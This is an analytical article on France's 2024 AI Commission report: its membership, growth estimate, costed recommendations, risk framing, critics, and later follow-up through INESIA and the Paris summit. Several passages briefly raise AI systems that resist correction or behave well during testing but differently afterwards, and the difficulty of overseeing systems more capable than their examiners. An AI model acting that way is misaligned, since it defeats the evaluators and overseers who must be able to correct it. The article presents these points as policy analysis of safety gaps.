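# France's 2024 AI Commission report, "IA : notre ambition pour la France"

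## The commission, its members and its plan

*IA : notre ambition pour la France* ("AI: Our Ambition for France") is a report on artificial intelligence policy that a French government commission submitted to President Emmanuel Macron on 13 March 2024. The economist Philippe Aghion and the executive Anne Bouverot chaired the fifteen-member body, the Commission de l'intelligence artificielle. It made 25 recommendations, on subjects ranging from school teaching to a European chip industry, and costed them at about €27 billion over five years. It also judged that the AI systems of the time would not lead to the end of humanity.

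Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, promised the commission to French business leaders on 28 August 2023 and launched it on 19 September, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Her office said in the press release, *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité* (Hôtel de Matignon, 2023), that AI's sudden arrival in daily life had raised many questions about ethics, productivity, work and the organisation of companies. It called the new body a committee on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. By the time the committee reported, it had dropped "generative" from its name and covered AI as a whole.

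The Ministère de la Culture (2023) described the commission's task as adapting the national AI strategy, informing government decisions and putting France at the forefront of AI. Given that last aim, the commission was unlikely to conclude that France should wait, so the open questions were how much to spend and on what.

The strategy to be adapted dated from 2018, when a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani launched it. The state had since committed about €3 billion over eight years, Aghion told a joint parliamentary hearing on 26 March 2024, according to the minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). At the same hearing, Bouverot praised Villani's work and said that France now had to move faster and invest more. In *AI* (2024), the official English edition of its report, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission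 credited the earlier programme with new specialised courses and stronger public research. It still found France far behind, with US investment in AI twenty times the French figure, or three to four times after adjusting for the size of the two economies. It wanted a new strategy by mid-2024, with a review every year, or twice a year if the technology kept developing as quickly.

### Members and method

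The Commission had just under six months to complete its work. Its fifteen members and fifteen rapporteurs (the officials and experts who did much of the drafting) met in 23 plenary sessions, on Fridays at the Collège de France in Paris. They counted 600 hearings with experts and interested parties, and about 7,000 people contributed through Agora, the government's consultation app. The members gave the text their "general approval", and the recommendations represent a "majority consensus". Individual members, such as the trade unionist or the Meta scientist, therefore did not necessarily agree with every line.

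Aghion, a professor at the Collège de France, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on innovation and growth. Bouverot chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, one of the country's leading research universities. Three other members worked for companies that build foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, Joëlle Barral directed research at Google DeepMind, and Arthur Mensch was co-founder and chief executive of Mistral, a Paris start-up then only a few months old. Cédric O, the junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, had since become a Mistral adviser and shareholder. Martin Tisné ran the AI Collaborative, a philanthropic programme that promotes AI in the public interest.

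Other members also came from industry. Bernard Charlès headed the software company Dassault Systèmes, Luc Julia was chief scientist at Renault, and Nozha Boujemaa was in charge of responsible AI at Ikea. The remaining members were Gilles Babinet of the National Digital Council, the law professor Alexandra Bensamoun, Isabelle Ryl and Gaël Varoquaux from the public computing institute Inria, and Franca Salis-Madinier of the CFDT union.

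Pause IA, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, objected in a counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("our fears for France"), that industry dominated the Commission and that no specialist in AI safety sat on it. The second claim fits the list of members. Boujemaa dealt with AI ethics inside a company, but no member was known for research on catastrophic misuse or on humans losing control of AI systems. The first claim is harder to support by a head count, since only six of the fifteen members, or seven counting O, had a company as their main employer. It looks stronger when applied to expertise in the largest models, because the members with experience of building them were mostly LeCun, Barral and Mensch, whose employers had a financial interest in what the government chose to fund or regulate.

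The French Artificial Intelligence Commission stated that its members served "in a personal capacity", for their expertise, and that they reached their conclusions independently of the executive and the legislature. This addresses concerns about pressure from ministers, but the statement does not mention members' employers. The co-chairs did not raise the matter in Parliament, where no deputy or senator asked about it, and they have made no known public reply to Pause IA. The closest remark is Bouverot's, in the Assemblée nationale minutes, that France needed places to study AI's risks. She cited a new institute on AI and society, founded by the École normale supérieure and Université Paris Dauphine, and stressed its full independence from the big technology companies.

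Some of the Commission's recommendations would clearly have suited its members' employers. It wanted the state to support open AI systems, which favours Meta and Mistral because both had released models for anyone to download, and it proposed a tax credit for firms that rent computing power to train models in France. But it also called for developers to disclose what data they train on and for tougher competition policy, naming Google, Amazon and Microsoft as the three firms that dominate cloud computing. This balance is roughly what one would expect when members from Google and Mistral, a copyright scholar and a union official all had to accept the text.

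### The growth estimate

The Commission based its economic case for the plan on a single estimate that AI could make French GDP €250–420 billion higher in 2034 than it would otherwise be, about as much as all of French industry contributes.

The Commission estimated AI's effect on growth by looking at how much earlier technologies of comparable importance had added to productivity growth. Its figures were 1.3 percentage points a year for electricity in Europe in the 1920s and about 0.8 for digital technology in the United States in the late 1990s and early 2000s. It then assumed that AI would do the same for France, where the government expected medium-term growth of 1.35% a year. Growth would then be 2.15% on the digital precedent and 2.65% on the electrical one. Compounding those rates for ten years from a GDP of about €2.7 trillion, roughly that of France, gives a gap with the no-AI path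 of about €250 billion in the digital case and €420 billion in the electricity case, or 8% and 14% of GDP. The executive summary's claim that annual growth "could double" therefore applies to the electricity case. On the digital precedent, growth rises by about 60%.

This estimate is an analogy rather than a forecast. The calculation includes no data on AI itself, such as the number of tasks it can perform, the price of computing power or the rate at which French firms adopt it. The two ends of the range come from two episodes in economic history, so the range doesn't show how likely a higher or lower result is. Aghion was fairly careful about this before Parliament, where he said that, based on earlier revolutions, one could expect around one extra point of growth a year for ten years.

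The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's evidence on AI itself came from individual workplaces. In an American study, customer-service staff with an AI assistant became 14% more productive in the first month and eventually 25%. Two experiments with consultants, managers and similar professionals found gains of 25% to 35% on typical tasks. These results make a large effect plausible, but estimating a national figure from them would require further assumptions about how many jobs resemble these and how fast employers reorganise. The Commission used the historical parallels instead.

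Those parallels suggest that the gains from AI could be delayed. Electricity took about twenty years to raise productivity because factories first kept the layout used for water power, with machines lined up along a central drive shaft. Owners could rearrange the floor only once each machine had its own electric motor, and the assembly line followed. The Commission expected a shorter delay for generative AI, which is easier to install and suits a service economy, and its projection starts in 2024. A delay of even a few years would greatly reduce the 2034 figure.

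The American digital boom is also an awkward choice for the lower case, because France had the same computers and gained much less from them. By the Commission's own figures, wealth per head grew by 29% in the United States and 14% in France between 2001 and 2022. So the low end of the range already assumes that France will do with AI what it failed to do with the internet. The members knew this and made it part of their argument for reform. They also blamed weak competition policy for the slowdown in American growth after the boom, and noted that this time the technology giants are in place from the start.

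The report presents the boost to growth as temporary. Once every firm has adopted AI, growth returns to its old pace, though the economy stays larger than it would have been. A lasting rise in the growth rate would require AI to speed up the production of new ideas as well as goods and services. The members thought this possible and pointed to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, but they considered the size of the effect "impossible to quantify" and left it out of the €250–420 billion estimate.

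The calculation also assumes that employment stays constant. To support this assumption, the Commission used a survey by the national statistics office to compare 321 French firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that did not. Total employment grew faster in the firms that adopted AI, although those that used it for administration or marketing cut mid-level administrative and commercial jobs. The Commission conceded that a firm that adopts AI may take customers, and therefore jobs, from its rivals. The data stop in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they relate only indirectly to generative AI, the technology that prompted the Commission's work.

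### The 25 recommendations and their cost

Every recommendation has a budget line and at least one ministry in charge. The figures are in millions of euros over five years.

| No. | Recommendation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public debate and collective understanding of AI | 10 |
| 2 | Research on AI's effects on jobs | 5 |
| 3 | Social dialogue on the use of AI at work | 0 |
| 4 | Support for open AI systems and outside inspection of them | 0 |
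| 5 | Environmental transparency and low-impact AI | 100 |
| 6 | AI throughout higher education, with an introduction at secondary school | 1,200 |
| 7 | Continuing training for the workforce | 200 |
| 8 | AI training for creative professions | 20 |
| 9 | Digital capacity and AI in public services | 5,500 |
| 10 | Health data and AI in care | 3,000 |
| 11 | AI tools in state education | 1,000 |
| 12 | Investment in digital companies and business transformation | 3,600 |
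| 13 | A European industry for AI chips | 7,700 |
| 14 | Computing power in France and Europe | 1,000 |
| 15 | A new approach to personal data | 16 |
| 16 | Infrastructure linking AI developers with holders of cultural data | 35 |
| 17 | Transparency duties under the EU's AI Act | 0 |
| 18 | Attracting and keeping world-class talent | 10 |
| 19 | An "AI exception" for public research | 1,025 |
| 20 | Use of AI across the economy, with a preference for European products | 2,600 |
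| 21 | AI in culture and the media | 60 |
| 22 | A diplomatic initiative for global AI governance | 300 |
| 23 | A national governance structure for AI | 5 |
| 24 | Public and private capacity to evaluate AI systems | 15 |
| 25 | Action against market concentration | 0 |

The English edition repeats the wording of number 18 beside line 19, but the money on line 19 is for the "AI exception". This trial would free public researchers from administrative constraints and raise their pay, in the hope of stopping them from leaving for American companies.

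The budget lines add up to €27.4 billion, or nearly €5.5 billion a year. The Commission rounded the annual figure down to €5 billion, and at the hearing the deputy Alexandre Sabatou cited a total of €25 billion, about €2.4 billion too low because of the rounding. The Commission divided the spending into five categories. Technological and industrial investment gets 45%, and deployment "at the service of citizens", meaning public services, health and schools, gets 35%. Spreading AI through the economy gets 10%, and public understanding, training and research together get 9%. French, European and global governance gets about 1%, or some €320 million, including €15 million for evaluating AI systems.

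A measure with a small budget can still be a priority, since a competition rule or a disclosure duty costs the state little. The largest budgets are harder to explain. Chips and public digital services together receive €13.2 billion, nearly half the plan, but neither is among the six main lines of action in the executive summary or the seven recommendations that Bouverot picked out for Parliament. The chip budget also looks small for its purpose. According to the Assemblée nationale minutes, Sabatou observed that Europe makes 6% of the world's semiconductors and that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had spent €7.4 billion on research and development in 2023 alone. The Commission's €7.7 billion was meant to last five years. Aghion had argued earlier in the session that Europe should aim for the coming generations of chips, and that investment on this scale required state involvement.

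Aghion argued that France could afford the plan because it amounted to 0.3% of public spending. That spending was already due to rise by more than €200 billion over five years, so the government would only have to choose which parts of it should grow faster. He also expected the resulting economic growth to help repay the public debt, which depends on the estimate for 2034 and its two precedents.

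The Commission had no power to carry out its plan. When the deputy Pierre Heniret asked who would steer the work, Bouverot referred the question to Parliament and wondered whether her group might obtain a progress review, perhaps every six months. Christine Lavarde, the senator co-chairing the session, replied that the Commission was free to follow up its own report.

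## How the report judged AI risks, including human extinction

The Commission devoted the first half of its report to twelve questions that the public might ask about AI, two of which concern the largest risks. Its answer to "Should we be afraid of AI?" (chapter 1.2) begins with "No", and its answer to "Should we prepare for an AI that's smarter than us?" (chapter 1.12) begins with "Yes". These two chapters total five pages and contain most of the Commission's case that the AI of the time would not end humanity.

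### Three classes of risk

The Commission compared AI to the railways. People once feared that the speed of trains would blind passengers. That fear proved baseless, but railways also had serious accidents, and governments had to respond. The Commission wanted the state to treat AI the same way, with precautions in proportion to the danger. It expected many separate tools rather than "one AI", so a medical tool would call for different precautions from an advertising tool.

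The Commission sorted the risks into three classes. Risks of imperfection arise because many AI systems work with probabilities and can be wrong while sounding fluent. It cited an American lawyer who did not realise that ChatGPT had given him fictitious cases. It expected technical progress to remove some of these errors, but thought others would persist where the training data are biased or false. Risks of malicious use include cybercrime, disinformation and help with making weapons. Systemic risks affect society as a whole, for example when a few countries and companies control the most advanced AI. The Commission also classed human extinction as a possible systemic risk.

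A diagram lists eighteen risks across the three classes, including "critical emergent behavior", which the Commission never explained. Researchers usually call a behaviour emergent when it appears in a model although nobody designed it, often as the model gets larger. "Critical" could mean anything from a dangerous new skill to a system that resists correction. The lack of explanation matters because this entry is the closest to what people who worry about extinction have in mind. The entry also fits badly with judging AI tool by tool, because behaviour that arises in a foundation model can appear in every product built on it.

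### The argument about extinction

The Commission's reasoning on extinction takes up one paragraph and has four steps:

1. No AI can yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, let alone threaten humanity's existence.
2. Such prospects are still hypothetical and may never materialise.
3. They therefore cannot be the "alpha and omega" of France's approach to AI.
4. They do call for vigilance, so France needs the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems, and institutions that can respond to new risks.

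The first step was true in March 2024, and few of the people who warn about extinction would have disputed it. They worry mostly about systems that developers have yet to build. A statement about the AI of 2024 doesn't contradict them, and on its own it gives no information about the AI of 2030.

The third step, that extinction risk should not be the whole of AI policy, is so modest that it hardly depends on the first two. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% could accept it and still want that risk to be a large part of AI policy. The report relies more on the premise about today's systems in the parts that most people will read. The executive summary contrasts the premise with "horror scenarios put forward by some", and chapter 1.2 uses it to support the opening "No". Readers of either passage are likely to form a view about whether AI is dangerous in general, which the premise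 can't support.

The standard in the first step is also a problem, because an AI system would not have to beat humans at every task to do enormous harm. One that was very good at virology or at breaking into computer networks might be enough if someone wanted to use it for harm. The Commission accepted this in principle when it put biosecurity and cyberterrorism in its diagram, but it left the point out of its paragraph on extinction.

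The Commission looked further ahead on other subjects than on extinction, where its premise covers only the present. It projected GDP to 2034 and estimated that by then France would need to fill about 56,000 jobs a year in AI development and 25,000 in AI deployment. The difference is defensible because growth and hiring have past trends to extrapolate from and extinction has none, so building the capacity to spot new dangers may be the most sensible thing a government can do. But that approach works only if warning signs appear early enough to act on, which depends on AI improving gradually (see chapter 1.12).

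### Machines that overtake humans gradually

In chapter 1.12, the Commission expected machines to surpass humans in "many, many areas". It expected progress because sensors in cars, robots and satellites would supply more data, computing power would get cheaper, and researchers would probably combine machine learning with older, rule-based symbolic methods. It thought AI assistants would probably be supporting people in every task, at work and at home, by the end of the decade.

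This is in tension with chapter 1.2. There, the Commission begins its reassurance by noting that no AI surpasses humans at everything, and says the prospect "may never materialize". Some thirty pages later, it expects the list of things that humans do better to keep shrinking. It doesn't commit to a date or to the list ever reaching zero, so the two chapters don't strictly contradict each other. But if the reassurance depends on human superiority, the Commission's own forecast implies that it weakens every year.

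The Commission wrote that "in all likelihood" AI systems would improve step by step and that superiority would not be sudden, but it gave no direct reason for this forecast. The closest it came to an argument was a passage on robots, where it wrote that the physical world is complicated, society changes slowly, and self-driving cars keep missing their deadlines. It added roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what is easy for people is often hardest for robots. These are good reasons to expect slow progress in robotics, but they have much less bearing on software that writes code, proves theorems or plans a cyberattack, none of which requires a body. The chapter's only footnote is attached to the definition and cites a paper on how to define levels of general AI, so it doesn't support the forecast.

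In its growth chapter, the Commission said AI might speed up research, which could make progress in AI itself faster. Aghion went a little further at the parliamentary hearing, saying that AI "can improve itself", according to the Assemblée nationale minutes. He meant this as a benefit of using AI for research. It is also the main reason some researchers expect AI to surpass humans quickly, since better AI could help build still better AI. The Commission did not consider how this effect would change its forecast of gradual change.

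Even if AI overtook people slowly, that would raise the question of how they could keep control of it. In the chapter's dark version of the future, "information bubbles" and cognitive influence weaken democracy, workers find themselves out of place, and a handful of companies or countries take most of the economic value. In all three cases, people or companies still control the machines.

### A warning with the wrong source

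The Commission introduces the extinction debate in Chapter 1.2 by saying that in spring 2023 sixty AI experts and famous people signed a declaration making the prevention of extinction a global priority, on a par with preventing pandemics or nuclear conflict. This describes the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. However, the footnote cites "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter that another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, published that March. The figure of sixty is wrong for both documents, since the May statement had more than 350 signatories when it came out and the March letter had thousands.

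The mistake doesn't affect the logic of the chapter, but it merges two different positions. The March letter called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May statement, which didn't call for a pause, while their companies kept building larger models. The report doesn't mention that some of the people behind the "horror scenarios" were running the leading AI companies, including the employer of one of the Commission's members.

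The Commission cited an Ipsos poll for the insurer AXA in which 68% of French respondents, 74% of Americans and 79% of Chinese favoured a pause in AI development. It treated these figures as a sign that fear and fascination go together, then discussed trains and electricity.

The Commission came closest to arguing against a pause in the chapter on prosperity, where it held that a country could keep AI out only by cutting itself off from the world's flow of information, as North Korea does. It also noted that Chinese income per head was only 10% to 20% below that of Britain or France in the mid-seventeenth century, but a fifth of theirs two centuries later, after China's rulers had turned away from trade and new technology. This is an argument against France standing aside while others go ahead, but it doesn't address proposals for all the leading developers to stop together. The Commission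 did not raise the serious objection that such an agreement might be impossible to enforce.

### The critics and the co-chairs

The most detailed criticism came from Pause IA, whose volunteers spent about 400 hours on their counter-report. Fourteen experts reviewed it, but each could choose which sections to read, so their number is little indication of how closely anyone checked a particular passage. The group deliberately focused on faults in the Commission's report, so the counter-report is a poor guide to the overall quality of the Commission's work, though this doesn't affect whether any given criticism is right.

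The report mentions some research on AI safety, so the criticism that it never does goes too far if taken literally. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission described how developers use human feedback in training to improve their systems, and said companies must be able to show that their precautions reduce risks to an acceptable level. It called red teaming, in which independent testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, a very promising method, and noted that experts did not yet agree on how to do it thoroughly. It also mentioned research on "machine unlearning", which would make a model forget something it had absorbed in training, and wanted countries to converge on common safety and security standards.

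The charge is much stronger if "AI safety research" means work on keeping very capable systems under human control. The passages on testing and standards cover errors, bias, leaks of confidential data and illegal content. They don't cover models that behave well during testing but differently afterwards, or methods for checking a system with more expertise than its examiners. The Commission expected machines to overtake humans in more and more areas, so these problems followed from its own forecast.

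The French AI safety field was small, which may be part of the explanation. CeSIA, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, is a newer Paris organisation that tries to reduce AI risks through education and policy work. It describes its courses at the École normale supérieure and in the MVA master's programme as the first and only accredited AI safety courses in France. Still, the Commission held 600 hearings, and researchers abroad had been publishing on the subject for years.

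Statements by two trade union confederations, the CFDT and the CGT, did not discuss extinction. In *Faire des travailleurs les acteurs de transformations numériques justes et responsables* (Mathieu, 2024), published the same day as the report, CFDT national secretary Luc Mathieu welcomed the recommendations on training and on negotiating the use of AI at work. He also noted that his union had taken part in the Commission's work. The CGT was more hostile in its statement on an opinion about AI that the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, a consultative assembly, was adopting. It reported strong demand for a moratorium among the members who prepared the opinion, and complained that the final version had been shaped by a wish to support France's coming AI summit, which it traced to the "Aghion report". The CGT wanted the International Labour Organization to write a global standard on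 AI at work, whereas the Commission had proposed a new world body.

No one raised human extinction at the parliamentary hearing either. Stéphane Piednoir, the senator co-chairing the session, hoped for less science fiction and more action, citing mass unemployment and miraculous growth as examples of fantasy. Aghion said the main fears were job losses and the concentration of power and wealth. When the senator Sylvie Vermeillet asked about deepfakes, Bouverot replied that watermarks could identify AI-generated videos, that the law should punish fraudulent uses, and that children should learn about the risks from nursery school. Aghion and Bouverot both accepted that they had not adequately covered AI's environmental impact, and Aghion thought it probably needed its own report.

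Bouverot also told the members that society had noticed some of the risks of social networks too late and should avoid repeating that with AI. Her remark conflicts with the reasoning of chapter 1.2. If she is right, the absence of a threat from today's systems is a weak reason to give little attention to tomorrow's.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and jobs

The Commission wrote that generative AI did not appear to make physical, chemical or biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did. Its only source was a study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They had teams plan biological attacks, some with a language model and the internet and some with the internet alone, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. This was reasonable evidence about the models of 2023, but it concerned planning rather than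 laboratory work and did not cover chemical or physical weapons.

Hong and colleagues (2026) later tested the practical side in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. The Commission had supported its claim with only one footnote, but the claim still held for these later models, at least for novices doing laboratory work.

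When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also switched on stronger safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it called this a precaution, because it had not established that the model was capable enough to require them but could no longer rule that out. The trial doesn't contradict this decision, since it measured only how novices did at a set of laboratory tasks. Still, it was no longer safe to assume that the Commission's comparison with an online search held for the newest models.

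The Commission saw nothing to suggest that AI would permanently shift the balance between cybercriminals and those who protect the public, provided that the defenders adopted AI too. It cited no source for this claim, which depends mostly on that condition. A hospital or town hall that was slow to adopt AI defences would face attackers who were already using AI.

Senator Pascale Gruny raised this difficulty at the hearing. She said local authorities had little money and were already under regular attack, and asked how they could protect themselves. In the Assemblée nationale minutes, neither co-chair answers her on that point.

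The Commission expected that AI would not cause mass unemployment. It relied on its comparison of French firms with and without AI, and on studies of which tasks AI could perform. The chapter's opening summary gives an estimate that AI could directly replace about 5% of jobs in a country like France, which matches a study by the International Labour Organization. The Commission also cited an International Monetary Fund study, whose method it called relatively similar. That study found 60% of jobs highly exposed to AI, with about half of those at high risk of automation. The opening summary omits this second figure, which amounts to about 30% of all jobs, six times the 5% estimate.

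The Commission also dismissed an older warning too early. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation within ten to twenty years. The Commission made sound criticisms of their method, such as its assumption that driverless vehicles would arrive rapidly, but it declared the prediction wrong "ten years on", with up to half of the period still to run.

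French deputies still regarded AI's effect on employment as an open question in the 2025–26 session, when the social affairs committee held a round table on it. The round table's title, in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 62*, includes the question of whether anyone can anticipate the effects. One speaker was Simon Bunel, an economist at France's central bank. He and Aghion had co-written the study of industrial machinery that the Commission cited as a precedent for its comparison of firms.

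That comparison broke jobs down by occupation and sex but not by age, so it could not show whether young people were finding it harder to get a first job. An employer can keep all its existing staff and still hire fewer beginners, and the people harmed then never appear in the firm's records.

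## Proposals to evaluate AI systems and create a World AI Organization

The Commission called for vigilance about dangers that had not yet appeared, and most of its proposals for this are in recommendations 22 to 25. Nearly all of the budget for these recommendations is for international diplomacy, at €300 million over five years, compared with €15 million for evaluating AI systems.

### Testing and auditing AI systems

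Companies test the AI systems they build, but a hospital or police force that buys one often has to trust the supplier's results. In recommendation 24, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission called for auditors who were independent of suppliers and worked to common standards. It expected some vendors to pay for audits to stand out from competitors, and others to need them because the EU's AI Act, then close to adoption, requires "high-risk" systems to pass a conformity assessment before sale.

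The EU AI Act states its requirements in general terms such as robustness, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have to turn these into criteria an auditor can measure. The French commission considered this work partly political because it involves deciding, for example, what counts as an unbiased recruitment tool, and it did not want companies alone to make that decision. It also wanted the standards to fit the software developers already use to test and document their models automatically, so that small firms would not have to produce the paperwork by hand.

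The standards were due in 2026, a target the AI Commission called ambitious. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were behind schedule. The delay weakens the second source of demand. Even once the rules apply, the Act lets many developers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so the market for independent audits may stay smaller than the AI Commission hoped.

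### One regulator or several

Each EU country has to name authorities that check the AI products on its market. The Commission advised against creating a single French body for this, which it called an "AI Safety Office". It argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, so every sector regulator will have to deal with it. An X-ray machine that contains AI is still a medical device, and medical regulators already know how to judge one. The Commission also argued that a central office would slow the growth of expertise elsewhere and make the French system less resilient. It preferred to leave enforcement with the regulators closest to each market and give them shared testing capacity.

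The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, had instead recommended in 2022 that a strengthened CNIL, the data protection authority, supervise AI. A single regulator is simpler for companies to deal with and can gather scarce specialists in one team. The Commission addresses that scarcity with shared testing capacity. Its design would work badly without this, because a dozen regulators would compete for the same few people. The chapter offers less on systems that belong to no sector, such as a chatbot that the same person consults about a rash, a lease and a pension.

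The government chose the Commission's approach. In September 2025, it published a scheme that spreads enforcement across existing regulators, with the consumer protection and anti-fraud office coordinating them. The regulators get technical support from ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, a state team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms. The scheme still needed Parliament's approval.

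### INESIA

Testing the most advanced models is separate from enforcing the AI Act. Under the Act, the European AI Office in Brussels, not French product regulators, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. A government may still want its own experts to test what a new model can do, especially in cyberattacks or weapons design. Britain and the United States announced institutes for this purpose in late 2023. The Commission said France needed the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems, but it did not propose an equivalent institute. In recommendation 24, it described an "ecosystem" close to everyday uses of AI.

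Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, nonetheless announced a French institute, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'IA (INESIA), on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris AI summit. According to Indiplomacy, INESIA is led by the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which reports to the prime minister. Its four members are ANSSI, PEReN, Inria and LNE, the national testing laboratory. LNE (2025) says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in language processing, image processing and robotics.

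INESIA's mission is to bring together existing bodies, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). The government did not create a new legal entity for it. No separate budget or headcount is publicly known, so its size depends on how many people the four members assign to it. By comparison, the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute.

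France also took part in a joint exercise to test AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the exercise, which Britain, Singapore and Japan led. One strand covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the other covered cybersecurity. The organisers were mainly studying how to run such tests, because small changes in method can have a large effect on the results, as the British institute UK AISI reported. The exercise is therefore useful groundwork for the common standards the Commission wanted, but it gives little idea of how dangerous any particular model is.

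Further funding came in September 2026, when Inria launched a research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. Its budget is €13.5 million, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), nearly as much as the Commission had requested for all of recommendation 24. The money comes from France 2030, the state's investment plan, and pays for research rather than routine product inspections.

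On 7 December 2026, nearly two years after its launch, the national institute, INESIA, published a first batch of its work. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presented this as France's attempt to gain influence in AI security while it was far behind the United States and China in building models. UK AISI, which started about a year before INESIA, had been publishing results from its tests of leading models since 2024.

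Recommendation 24 has been partly adopted. INESIA matches its call for shared public expertise, though the institute's link to the defence secretariat gives it a stronger focus on national security than the Commission had proposed. The report named only the economy ministry as the lead for evaluation. The private half of the plan has advanced less. LNE and the standards organisation Afnor already offered AI certification before the report appeared, and the legal duty meant to bring auditors more customers has been slow to take effect.

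### The World AI Organization

The Commission counted at least fifty international AI initiatives, most involving France. None could set binding rules, and the Commission thought none had the resources or legitimacy to govern AI effectively. In Recommendation 22, it therefore called for a diplomatic effort to found a World AI Organization by treaty.

States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats in the World AI Organization. Individual representatives would hold the rest, in four colleges for research, private bodies working in the public interest, companies, and "territories", which the chapter does not define. If the colleges were equal in size, companies would have an eighth of all seats. The Commission rejected an organisation of states alone because private companies do much of the research and control how the technology spreads. It also rejected having separate standard-setting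 bodies for industry and states, as in air transport, because a few large AI companies would dominate the industry body.

The organisation would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. It would also assess the state of knowledge about AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate, and choose priorities for projects of global interest. An executive of at most ten people would run it. A specialised, highly autonomous body could handle the standards, which would give some protection against pressure from governments and firms.

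The funding rule could undo some of this balance. States would pay half the costs and non-state members the other half. Universities and charities have far less money than the big AI companies, so those companies could end up paying most of the non-state half while holding only a quarter of its seats. The Commission didn't say how it would prevent large contributors from gaining informal influence.

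Membership was a harder problem, because the executive summary proposes to start with "a coalition of like-minded countries", whose standards would bind only its members. The Commission hoped that France could act as a "point of equilibrium" between the United States and China. Without the United States, the organisation would have had no authority in the home country of most leading developers. The timetable was also very short. The chapter recommends setting up the organisation at the summit that France was due to host in late 2024 or early 2025, though a later passage asks only that its foundations be laid by then.

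The Commission proposed an International Fund for Public Interest AI, with about €500 million a year for free and open AI services, independent research, and innovation in fields such as health and the environment. The fund would be separate from the World AI Organization so that the body setting the rules would not also hand out grants. It would take voluntary donations, while the organisation would rely on compulsory contributions. The Commission budgeted €300 million for recommendation 22, so France could have covered at most 12% of the fund's first five years, and less if any of that money went to the organisation.

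Under the last part of the plan, "1% AI", all major investors in computing power would commit 1% of that capacity to developing countries. The Commission did not say how large an investor had to be to take part, who would choose the recipients, or who would pay for the electricity.

### What the Paris summit produced

Macron put Anne Bouverot, one of the Commission's two co-chairs, in charge of preparing the AI Action Summit as his special envoy. The World AI Organization was supposed to begin at the summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

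The summit did not create a World AI Organization. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a non-binding statement in favour of open and inclusive AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. US Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation. France had hoped to balance the United States and China, but could hardly do so when the United States had rejected even a voluntary text.

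*La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, called the summit a success that confirmed the country's special place on the international stage. That is a reasonable judgement of France's diplomatic standing, but the summit fell well short of the Commission's goal of an organisation with binding powers.

The Commission's proposal for a fund fared much better. At the summit, France and a group of other governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a partnership to finance AI in the public interest. It started with $400 million in commitments and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years, or $500 million a year, almost exactly the figure in the Commission's report. Martin Tisné, a Commission member and the summit's envoy for public-interest AI, founded Current AI and became its chair. He also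 ran the philanthropic AI Collaborative, one of the partnership's backers.

Critics of the Commission had worried mainly about its members from industry, but the clearest link between a member and an outcome is through Tisné's work in philanthropy. This doesn't necessarily mean that Tisné gained anything improper. The link helps explain why the fund survived when the rest of the plan did not, since the fund had someone ready to run it and donors ready to pay. It also needed no treaty. The initial commitments were still less than the annual budget the Commission had wanted.

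The summit produced no commitment to "1% AI". Its final statement listed computing power among the things a new public-interest initiative would support, but set no percentage and placed no duty on companies.

Other institutions later took up parts of the work proposed for the World AI Organization. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular global dialogue on governance. The panel comes close to the scientific role the Commission had in mind, but it can't set standards. In July 2025, China had proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. The AI summit series continued in New Delhi in February 2026 and again relied on voluntary commitments.

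Recommendation 22 has been partly adopted. France launched a large diplomatic initiative, which is all the recommendation's wording strictly requires, and a fund resembling the proposed one exists. The World AI Organization and "1% AI" have not been adopted.

### Governance within France

Recommendation 23 is the vaguest of the four. The English edition describes the proposed national governance ecosystem as "open" in the chapter and "powerful" in the cost table. The surrounding pages are almost entirely about the world organisation. The executive summary is slightly more detailed and recommends a structured network for evaluation and market surveillance, along with continuous work on AI's future effects on society.

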